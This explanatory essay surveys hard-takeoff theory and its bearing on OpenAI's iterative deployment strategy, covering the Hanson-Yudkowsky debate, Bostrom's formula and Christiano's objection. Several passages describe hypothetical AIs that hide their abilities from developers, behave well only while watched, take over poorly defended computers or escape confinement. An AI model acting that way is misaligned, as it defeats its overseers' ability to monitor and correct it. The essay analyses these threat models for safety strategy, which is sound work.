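# Hard takeoff and iterative deployment in AI developers' strategy

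## What a hard takeoff is, and what the developers had to decide

An advanced AI developer can release each new system to the public early, keep it inside the company, or not build it. The choice is hardest for a company whose leaders fear a sudden leap, in which an AI of roughly human ability turns within days or months into one that nobody can control. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the leading AI developers, and the heads of both have written about AI as a possible threat to human survival.

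Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Most writers picture it happening through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Self-improvement is "full" when no human takes part. A hard takeoff is the classic version of the transition, in which an AI improves itself faster than anyone can respond and is soon beyond human control.

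### Origin of the idea

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought human survival depended on building one early. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was more pessimistic about this process. He expected it to begin between 2005 and 2030 and to move faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he thought it might surprise even the researchers who set it off.

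Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to exceed the limits of human biology, took up the idea on their email lists. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to comment on Vinge's essay, and then opened the debate to the Extropians list. The 15 posts in the selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) include two by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and became the best-known advocate of the hard-takeoff view. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the argument systematically and brought it to general readers. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the field separated from transhumanism between 2013 and 2022, the period in which OpenAI began.

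### Five separable claims

The classic picture combines five claims, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others:

1. Self-improvement feeds on itself, so that each generation of AI brings the next one sooner.
2. The passage is too fast for people to respond.
3. Capability jumps, with no intermediate systems to give warning or practice.
4. One project pulls far ahead of all the others.
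5. There is one try, because the first serious failure is irreversible.

Feedback loops vary in strength. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, uses Google to illustrate a weak one. If Google makes searching 10% faster and its own staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the improvement saves 0.05% of their time, and Google's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. That loop is real but far too weak to cause a runaway. Bostrom's argument depends on a loop strong enough to reach what he called the crossover, the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

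Whether a takeoff is too fast depends on the people who have to respond as well as on the AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects that decisions will have to be made far faster than human institutions can handle, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. In the discussion under *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant proposed measuring the time from when senior officials grasp that AGI and superintelligence are coming to when AI systems acting together could take over. That period would depend partly on who was in government, which makes it awkward to forecast, but it is close to what "too fast" means in practice.

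A strong feedback loop would not necessarily put one company far ahead of the others. Many companies could automate their research at a similar pace and buy one another's tools, so that the whole industry accelerated together. Hanson, who debated the matter at length with Yudkowsky, doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. Older definitions of a hard takeoff obscure this question because they include the assumption that one project pulls ahead. LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, for example, describes it as a fast, abrupt and "local" increase in capability.

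The claim that there is only one try depends partly on the claim that takeoff would be fast. The textbook from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, illustrates this by comparison with current language models. When developers learn that users can talk a model out of its safeguards, they fix the fault in the next version. In a fast takeoff, they might have to find every such fault beforehand, because the system could become too powerful to modify before the fix was ready. Yet slow progress would not guarantee a second try. An AI that behaved well only while it expected to be caught could pass years of inspection and then fail in a way that developers could not repair.

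### What "slow" and "fast" have meant

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. LessWrong's older definition of a hard takeoff covers minutes to months, so a six-month takeoff is hard by that definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on alignment at OpenAI (the degree to which an AI pursues what its developers and users intend), proposed a different measure in 2018. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at roughly the recent rate of 3%, doubling takes about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore involves growth about six times as fast as today's, which then speeds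 up further.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for past takeoffs that would fail the test, meaning that world output doubled without having doubled earlier in up to four times as many years. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years, and something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates for those periods are sparse, but the earlier case coincides with the beginning of agriculture, so the record only partly supports the view that a fast takeoff would be unprecedented.

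A takeoff can pass Christiano's test and still feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI substitutes perfectly for human work and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the figures are as follows.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
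| 2 | 100 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 100 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this is a slow takeoff by the test. AI output grows from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years, with most of the change in the last two. If AI output grew much faster than threefold a year, the same model would give a fast takeoff.

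Forecasts of how long a takeoff will last also depend on the chosen starting point. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson estimated the time between AI that could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could do all of them. He gave about a 50% chance that this would take less than three years. For AI research alone, he put the chance at about 30%, because he expected research to be automated earlier than the rest of the economy, so AI would reach 20% of research tasks before it reached 20% of all tasks. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review of his work, compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly lower than the one beside it but the slope is too steep to ski down safely.

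Yudkowsky rejected economic output as a yardstick altogether. In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether weaker AI would transform the economy before superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until the world ended abruptly, partly because output depends on adoption as well as ability. He pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in about a day, and that approval takes up most of the remaining time. He seems right on this point, because an economy can adopt a technology slowly while the technology improves quickly. Steady economic growth is therefore weak evidence that capability is rising slowly.

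### Why continuous does not mean slow

Continuity means there are no large jumps in capability between successive systems, but it doesn't settle how fast the takeoff is. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of the word "slow" imagined developers reaching superintelligence purely by using more computation. In this example, superintelligence takes 10<sup>34</sup> arithmetic operations, and the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10<sup>33</sup>. Getting from one to the other may take only a year, even though each model is only somewhat larger than the last. According to the post itself, a smooth takeoff may well be faster than an abrupt one, because useful AI would contribute to AI research from an early stage.

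Some forecasters use "continuous" for a third property, predictability. They call progress continuous when a new result falls on the trend that earlier results suggested. In 2025 OpenAI contrasted a continuous arrival of AGI with a sudden one. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, written by one author who does not speak for the whole institute, drew on the ambiguity of "continuous" to object that being able to predict the future makes nobody safer if the prediction is that the world will change beyond recognition within a few years. The objection shows that progress can be continuous without being gradual. Continuity still has some value, because a developer who moves in small steps can study a slightly weaker system before each stronger one, but how much this helps depends on how long the developer has to study it.

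Whether a takeoff looks continuous also depends on what is measured. Yudkowsky granted that one can always find some smooth quantity in hindsight. The first nuclear reactor, for example, was already close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it did. In his account, AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, added little to earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength. Techniques, abilities and effects on the world can follow differently shaped curves, so a developer who tracks only one may miss a jump in another.

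### The companies and their choice

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory to build AGI that benefits everyone. It released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022 and now sells access to its models through a commercial arm. OpenAI releases successive systems and applies the lessons of each to the next, a practice it calls iterative deployment. It defends this practice by arguing that society needs time to adapt.

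Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company develops the Claude models. It argues that it should do so because safety researchers need frontier models to study, meaning those at or near the highest capability reached at the time.

Both companies decide whether to build a model separately from whether to release it. In training, a developer uses large amounts of computation to form the model's abilities. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model in its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, before or without releasing it publicly. Public release gives outsiders access through a product, a paid connection for other companies' software, or publication of the model itself.

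These stages matter because the feedback in a hard takeoff occurs during internal deployment. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined a laboratory that uses an AI on a dozen internal experiments and then applies the next generation to its own improvement. Encouraged by the result, the staff give it ten times the computing power. The resulting system understands that it has reason to hide its abilities. Nobody outside the laboratory has used any of these models. Yudkowsky offered the story as one case among many, to show that close technical precursors need not have visible effects, and he had no evidence that events would take this course. But it shows that a company could create all the conditions for a runaway without releasing any system to the public.

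Keeping a powerful system closed also assumes that the developer can contain it, which Vinge thought impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of the prisoners' time, he argued, they would surely come up with helpful advice that also set them free. Early release avoids reliance on secrecy and lets outsiders find faults, but the developer learns little from those faults about a later system if capability jumps in between.

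The remaining option is not to build. The MIRI piece argues that a developer who sees a decent chance of human extinction should wait until it knows how to avoid it. Vinge had already given the standard reply in 1993, which is that the advantages of automation are so great that anyone who abstains only ensures that someone else builds it first. That reply only predicts what rivals will do. To justify building, a company that accepts it must also assume that things will go better with its own system in the lead than with a competitor's.

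## The argument for a hard takeoff and the strategy drawn from it

Whether a developer should build AI at all depends largely on whether a runaway is likely. Good first argued that it is, in a few sentences. Yudkowsky later described how the runaway might work, and Bostrom gave a formula for its speed.

### Good's argument and its gap

Good's ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at intellectual activities, including designing machines. He thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Some quotations of the passage omit its final condition. In the version on the reading site Bookmate, the claim about the last invention holds only if the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

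Good's definition implies only that the first machine could design one better machine. An explosion also requires each improved designer to make a further improvement of roughly equal size. The philosopher David Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis, and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated it as the open question. Suppose instead that the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, and each later gain is half the one before it (5%, then 2.5%, and so on). Capability would keep rising, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

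A second gap in Good's argument is that he compared the machine with any single person, but engineers work in large communities that share tools and results. A machine that outdoes the best individual engineer may still make slower progress than the whole profession. Hanson made this objection four decades later.

### Why self-improvement might run away

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson, who then wrote for the same blog, debated hard takeoff in a long series of posts. MIRI published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is a sound effect that the two used to mean explosive self-improvement.

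Yudkowsky's central idea was to separate the process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than natural selection, but cats do not redesign natural selection. People invented writing and science, but they still think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. In each case the improver, which Yudkowsky called a "protected" level, stayed almost fixed while its products accumulated. The rare changes that did reach this level, such as sexual reproduction, made everything afterwards go faster. An AI able to rewrite its own design would have no protected level. Yudkowsky therefore thought that growth rates from biology and economics, which all come from periods with a nearly fixed improver, were a poor guide to what such an AI would do.

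Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) uses a bond to illustrate the effect of reinvesting improvements. An investor who spends the interest gains the same amount every year, while one who uses it to buy more bonds gets compound growth. Yudkowsky expected a long chain of reinvested improvements either to stop quickly or to accelerate extremely fast. Gentle acceleration on a human timescale would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow possibility he called the soft takeoff "keyhole".

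Yudkowsky declined to put numbers on any of this because real development would include too many jumps and bottlenecks. One reader objected that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions cannot rule out a six-month takeoff either. Yudkowsky answered that predicting an asteroid's path is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit Earth. His answer is sound only if the keyhole is small.

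The same post gives several reasons to expect jumps, and most of them have nothing to do with feedback:

- An AI might improve itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years, and then obtain far more computing power by renting it or taking over poorly defended machines. Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might yield only ten times the speed of improvement. That would still cut fifty years to five.
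- Processors run at about two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If researchers have fast hardware and do not know how to make it think, the right discovery could put all of it to use at once. Later writers call this a compute overhang, meaning computing power that exists but that nobody yet uses for AI.
- At some point an AI would understand the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. Yudkowsky expected the real explosion to start there.

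He also pointed to human evolution. By his figure, chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA, and their brain anatomy is broadly similar, yet only humans build technology. This might mean that general intelligence has a threshold past which a small change in design brings a large change in ability. Yudkowsky said the comparison only lightly suggested this, since humans and chimpanzees separated long enough ago for a good deal of complex adaptation.

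By 2013 Yudkowsky had a more careful way to frame the feedback question, using Enrico Fermi's nuclear pile, which sustained the first human-made chain reaction in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as fission products broke down. Had *k* been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this beforehand. He had calculated which layer of uranium would make the pile critical, and he had his team pull out the control rod in small steps. Yudkowsky observed that an experimenter who kept stacking bricks out of curiosity could have caused a disaster.

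He added that he was not arguing by analogy, and that nobody understands thinking well enough to do Fermi's calculation for an AI. But he used *k* to label three views of what happens when an AI reinvests its abilities in improving itself:

| View | Case for it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| *k* below 1, a "fizzle" | Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain | Millions of geniuses achieve only a little more than one |
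| *k* slightly above 1, a "combustion" | The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, with many minds reinvesting their results | Growth accelerates across the whole economy, and people have some chance to react |
| *k* far above 1, an "explosion" | Human intelligence evolved without exponentially growing effort | One system pulls ahead on software and existing hardware before anyone builds new chip factories |

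Yudkowsky tentatively attributed the middle view to Hanson and held the last one himself. His main evidence was that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this was a drastic simplification. The evidence counts against a barrier just below human intelligence, but it gives little information about how hard the problem becomes above that level, where an explosion would have to take place.

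### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's version, which *Superintelligence 6* reproduces, is:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Programmers and scientists supply it at first, and later a highly developed system can supply it too, according to the reading notes *Timing and takeoff (75-80)*. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent by applying effort, the inverse of the system's responsiveness. It can differ between routes to superintelligence and between stages of one route. Doubling the effort makes intelligence rise twice as fast if recalcitrance stays the same, but leaves the pace unchanged if recalcitrance also doubles.

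Bostrom's formula is close to true by definition, because he gave no independent way to measure intelligence or recalcitrance. It is useful mainly for sorting arguments about why a takeoff would be fast. Improvement could be easy, or the effort behind it could grow enormously, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* found the case for easy improvement weak. Bostrom relied heavily on overhangs of hardware and of written knowledge that an AI could absorb. An overhang gives only a one-off gain, and the guide suggested that developers had probably already used up both. Fast hardware growth would help, but it would help any other software project just as much. Evidence from other technologies is mixed. According to *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, costs in many industries fall as cumulative production rises,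 which might suggest that improvement gets easier with practice. But part of that fall comes from technology developed elsewhere, and in many cases continued work on one system brings diminishing returns.

Bostrom's argument therefore depends mostly on the growth of optimization power. That power would grow first as human interest made the project larger, and then as the system drove more and more of its own improvement.

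### A worked example

A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of the loop. Let *A* be an AI's capability, and let its proportional growth rate scale as *A<sup>e</sup>*. In symbols, for some constant *r*:

d*A*/d*t* = *r* × *A* × *A<sup>e</sup>*

In Bostrom's terms, this system supplies all its own optimization power, in proportion to its capability. Recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, stays constant if *e* is zero, falls as capability grows if *e* is positive, and rises if *e* is negative.

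Here *r* is set so that the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2<sup>−*e*</sup> times as long as the one before, a factor of 0.87 when *e* = 0.2. When *e* is positive, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period of 12 / (1 − 2<sup>−*e*</sup>) months. The table gives all times in months.

| *e* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th | First ten together | All doublings |
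|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 12 | 13.8 | 20.9 | 41.8 | 242 | no limit |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 120 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 70 | 93 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.02 | just under 24 | 24 |

No real AI will reach infinite capability, whether after 24 months or 93. Manufacturing chips and running experiments take time, and physics limits what any given computer can do, so the formula stops holding well before the final date. Yudkowsky accepted that such limits exist but argued that they make little difference to the forecast if they lie far above the level of human brains.

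The curve is continuous in every row, so the AI passes through every intermediate level, but there may not be enough time to learn from the systems at those levels. With *e* = 1, capability is 2 at month 12, 4 at month 18, 8 at month 21 and 24 at month 23. At the end of each doubling, the time left before the formula's limit equals the time that doubling took. A government that noticed the first doubling and then spent 18 months passing a law would finish six months after that limit. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes the same pattern. Early AI systems speed up research a little, so the first stages take slightly less time than one would expect, and the last stages take far less because AI is by then doing most of the work.

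With a weaker loop, several years of manageable progress would also be poor evidence that progress will stay manageable. If *e* = 0.2, the first thousandfold increase takes almost six years, the second about 17 months and the third about four months.

The model also counts against Yudkowsky, because a range of values of *e* on either side of zero gives change on a human timescale, which makes his keyhole wider than he suggested. With *e* = 0.05, the tenth doubling still takes almost nine months and the formula's limit lies 29 years away. Over the first few years, this progress would be hard to tell from ordinary exponential growth. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* made a related complaint, that the growth constant in Yudkowsky's own equation can take any value and that no line separates fast from slow. Yudkowsky might answer that *e* would not stay constant, since he expected feedback to amplify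 every small irregularity in the curve. The disagreement is then about the size and stability of *e*, which researchers have since tried to measure.

### Hanson's objection: many parties, many small innovations

By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson predicted that the world economy would come to double every one to twelve months. But he doubted that one project would get far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson asked readers of the blog to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools are good for improving one another. UberTool keeps its best versions to itself and uses them to build better ones, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, he noted, and favourable bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than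 three such bursts in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had the right idea years before almost anyone else, and his skilled team was using its tools to make better ones. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of makers and users.

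Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools made people somewhat more productive but never reached the protected level, which was their brains. He contrasted this with an AI that improved the part of itself that does the improving. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was relying on a new and untested theory, while he himself used what economists and other social scientists had long known about innovation. He also proposed testing the theory against the history of life. If changes to the improver matter most, the largest accelerations should coincide with the arrival of natural selection and of human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science.

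Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their debate suggests. Hanson listed conditions that let the best competitor get far ahead of the rest, such as quality that depends on a few crucial choices, or early wins that make later wins easier. He also listed conditions that keep competitors close together, such as copying one another, following the same standards and buying one another's products. He thought that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more. Yudkowsky accepted all of these conditions and added a few, including the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this speed explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

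Engelbart's failure shows that a loop of tools improving tools is not enough for a takeover, but it is weaker evidence about AI because Engelbart's loop needed a person at its centre. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out a difficulty for his scenario too, which is that people will do all the early work of improving an AI, possibly for many years, and the AI will then depend for a time on the human economy for its parts. The more an AI needs chips, data and experimental results from outside, the more its progress depends on everyone else's, and the stronger Hanson's case becomes.

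Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be scanned copies of human brains, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. His argument about small innovations applies to any technology that many groups can improve, so it does not depend on this prediction.

### Christiano's objection: the slightly worse system comes first

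Christiano became the next leading critic of the view that takeoff would be abrupt. His objection is compatible with a strong feedback loop and very rapid change, and it concerns the period before the decisive system arrives. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI first. He added that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The most powerful system would therefore arrive in a world that had already changed, where others had systems nearly as good.

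The comparison between humans and chimpanzees seems to contradict this. Christiano argued that evolution did not select for the kind of usefulness people want from AI, and that chimpanzees are poor at technology because they were never selected for it. AI developers work directly on usefulness, so it should rise more steadily.

In his 2021 answer to the essay, Yudkowsky granted that a slightly worse system nearly always comes first, but denied that its effect must be nearly as large. He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those were not aircraft that flew a little more slowly. His most worrying example was an AI that wants to act against its operators' wishes. Such an AI has reason to behave well and wait while it can hide only 95% of what it does,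 but to act once it can hide everything. A small gain in ability would then completely change its behaviour, and observations of the weaker system would have falsely reassured the operators.

Christiano's explanation of the chimpanzees suggests that his case for continuity is weakest for some of the abilities that matter most to safety. He observed that features of a technology change abruptly all the time when nobody is optimizing for them. Developers optimize for skill in programming and research because they use and sell it, so those abilities should improve fairly smoothly. Nobody sets out to improve an AI's skill at concealment, but it could emerge as a by-product of other abilities, and by Christiano's reasoning it might change suddenly.

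He still expected the whole process to take only a few years, and thought that people could easily fail to cope unless they prepared in advance. But he disagreed about what they should prepare for. He imagined AGI arriving in a world already in upheaval, whereas he thought many of the people he disagreed with imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that one group was about to gain a decisive advantage.

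### The advice, and the claims it depends on

The writers who expected a hard takeoff gave practical advice on how to reach one safely, rather than recommending that people simply avoid AI. Yudkowsky held that a hard takeoff could turn out well or badly, depending on the AI's goals and on whether its programmers had worked out how to give it good ones.

People who expected a hard takeoff wanted a theory of AI before anyone built it. If capability jumps and the first serious failure is irreversible, developers can't practise on a dangerous but manageable system beforehand or correct the failure afterwards. A project would then have to understand its design before switching it on, as Fermi understood his nuclear pile. The theory also had to cover the AI's goals. Dai and Crowley's wiki entry on *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists the need for a theory of "Friendliness", Yudkowsky's word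 for goals that are safe for people, among the debate's main subjects.

If a few insights are enough to start a strong feedback loop, developers have a reason to keep their results secret. Publishing a discovery that turns a slow program into a runaway would give careless groups the same power. Yudkowsky thought rival AI projects would share less than Engelbart did with his fellow scientists, because they might have different goals and would think they were racing for a single prize.

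The preference for a small, trusted project depends on the claim that one project will get far ahead of the others. If one does, whoever builds the winning system determines the outcome for everybody, so the character and competence of that group matter more than the state of the industry. A small group can also keep secrets more easily. And if its AI is aligned and first, that AI never has to compete with hostile AIs of similar strength.

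Finally, these writers urged more caution than the systems of their day seemed to require. If a takeoff is too fast for people to respond, only preparations made beforehand would help, so the harmlessness of present systems is no reason to wait. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the fourth chapter of Bostrom's book of the same name, quotes his warning that "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

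Much of this advice is mistaken if capability does not jump. Theorists who work without real systems may prepare for the wrong kind of machine. In 2008 Yudkowsky pictured an AI rewriting its own source code. One of his readers replied that a working AI would probably have a small core program, already well optimized, and that its mind would consist mostly of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections. That describes today's language models fairly well, and a theory of self-editing programs is of limited use for making them safe. Secrecy also does more harm if capability grows without a jump, because it keeps outsiders from finding faults in weaker systems while those faults are still easy to fix. Repeated alarms about harmless systems may also lead people to ignore an alarm that matters, and OpenAI met a version of that complaint in 2019 when it held back its language model GPT-2.

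But the worked example limits this criticism. If doublings come every few weeks, intermediate systems would exist, but nobody would have time to study them properly, so some theory and some of the caution would still have to come first.

If no project pulls far ahead, the advice to rely on a small trusted group fails most completely. However good the group's judgment, its rivals may build the dangerous system a few months later, so safety would depend on rules or agreements that cover every serious developer. If Hanson was right that progress comes from thousands of small insights, a secretive team would also fall behind, because it would have to discover on its own what other developers learn from one another.

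Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions lead to opposite policies on secrecy. Hanson told readers who feared that one competitor would dominate to encourage whatever keeps competitors close together, such as information leaks and shared standards, whereas secrecy widens the gaps between them. His advice makes sense for someone who mainly fears domination by one company or government. But someone who thinks any badly designed superintelligence would be fatal, whoever built it, would oppose leaks, because they increase the number of groups able to build one.

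One reader of *Hard Takeoff* used numbers to explain why being fairly confident in the classic picture is not enough to justify the strategy. Suppose that a hard takeoff is 90% likely and almost hopeless, and that a strategy gives people a 1% chance of surviving it. Suppose also that the other 10% is a gentler future that people would survive without the strategy but not with it. The strategy then adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of survival and subtracts 10. Another reader defended planning for the most dangerous situation that people could still survive, which is reasonable when the plan does little harm in other cases. Research on an AI's goals meets that condition fairly easily. Secrecy and concentration in one project do not, because both can do real damage if progress is gradual and there are many competitors. A developer who expected gradual progress and many competitors had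 reason to do nearly the opposite, and release weaker systems to the public while people could still repair the mistakes.

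## OpenAI's argument for releasing AI gradually

OpenAI's case for gradual release begins with the hard-takeoff writers' fear that AGI could be an existential risk. In February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote that the company would operate as if the risks of AGI were existential, although some people in the field think they are fictitious. He also thought it neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing AGI forever, because the benefits would be so large. He preferred a gradual transition to AGI over a sudden one.

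Altman had less faith in theory than Yudkowsky and his supporters, who wanted a theory before anyone built the AI. He argued that the best decisions would depend on the path the technology took, and that most expert predictions had been wrong so far, which made it very difficult to plan without real-world experience. He therefore thought OpenAI should release successively stronger systems, observe the results and adjust. He hoped this would minimize "one shot to get it right" situations.

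### The steps and their premises

The argument has five steps. Each depends on a premise that OpenAI mostly left unstated.

| Step | Premise |
|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a system weaker than those it expects to build later | Each system differs only a little from the one before |
| Users, companies and governments work with it | The public sees roughly what the laboratory has |
| Misuse and faults come to light | The failures are visible, and people can recover from them |
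| Lawmakers write rules, others build defences, and OpenAI improves its next system | Institutions learn as fast as models improve |
| OpenAI releases a stronger system into a better-prepared world | The other premises still hold at the higher level of ability |

If all the premises hold, the stakes rise only as people get better at handling them.

The steps have to be small because a lesson from one system helps with the next only if the two are alike. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who thought iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, listed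 GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible jumps among OpenAI's own products. These jumps show that steps can be large, but since none caused a catastrophe, they don't show that large steps were unmanageable at that level of ability.

For early release to work, the public's understanding of AI also has to stay close to the frontier. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, was otherwise critical of OpenAI but granted that it was not doing much research in secret and then releasing it all at once. A company could still use a much stronger model internally while the public adapted to a weaker one.

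Whether people can recover from a failure depends partly on the form of release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it when something goes wrong. Once the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, anyone can keep a copy. Mowshowitz therefore thought a developer could release far more aggressively while it kept control of the model. In his essay, Altman mentioned both forms as ways to spread the use of AI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them. Any method of learning from release carries this risk. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on the early harms being small enough to bear, and Altman claimed that people could work out what they wanted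 "while the stakes are relatively low".

The premise about institutions is the weakest, because releasing AI more often makes each step smaller without changing how much AI advances in a year. Suppose AI advances by 12 units a year on some scale, and courts, schools and regulators can absorb 4. A company could release one step of 12 each year or one step of 1 each month. The smaller steps are easier to study and reverse, but under either schedule the institutions fall 8 units further behind each year.

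Altman seems to have recognized this, because his essay also called for AGI developers to coordinate and slow down at critical junctures, and for the most advanced efforts to agree at some point to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. Those measures would reduce the 12, but OpenAI could not bring them about by releasing products. Altman also expected the last stages of the transition to go quickly even if it started slowly, which would widen the gap at the worst time.

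He wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for example because releases were helping malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race. He gave no measure for deciding when that had happened. He did offer assurances about who could act on such a shift, writing that OpenAI capped its shareholders' returns and that a non-profit governed the company and could override its commercial interests. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, taken in March 2026, carries a notice from October 2025 that the post contains outdated information about OpenAI's structure. The post still contains the argument for gradual release, but readers can no longer rely on its account of the company's incentives.

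### Continuous and discontinuous worlds

In March 2025, OpenAI explained the basis for this argument more explicitly in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

OpenAI argued that the right safety strategy depends on whether AGI arrives in a sudden jump or through continuous progress. Before a sudden jump, developers can only practise for the moment, and they learn by treating present systems with more caution than those systems seem to need. With continuous progress, they make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so OpenAI concluded that "in the continuous world view, deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

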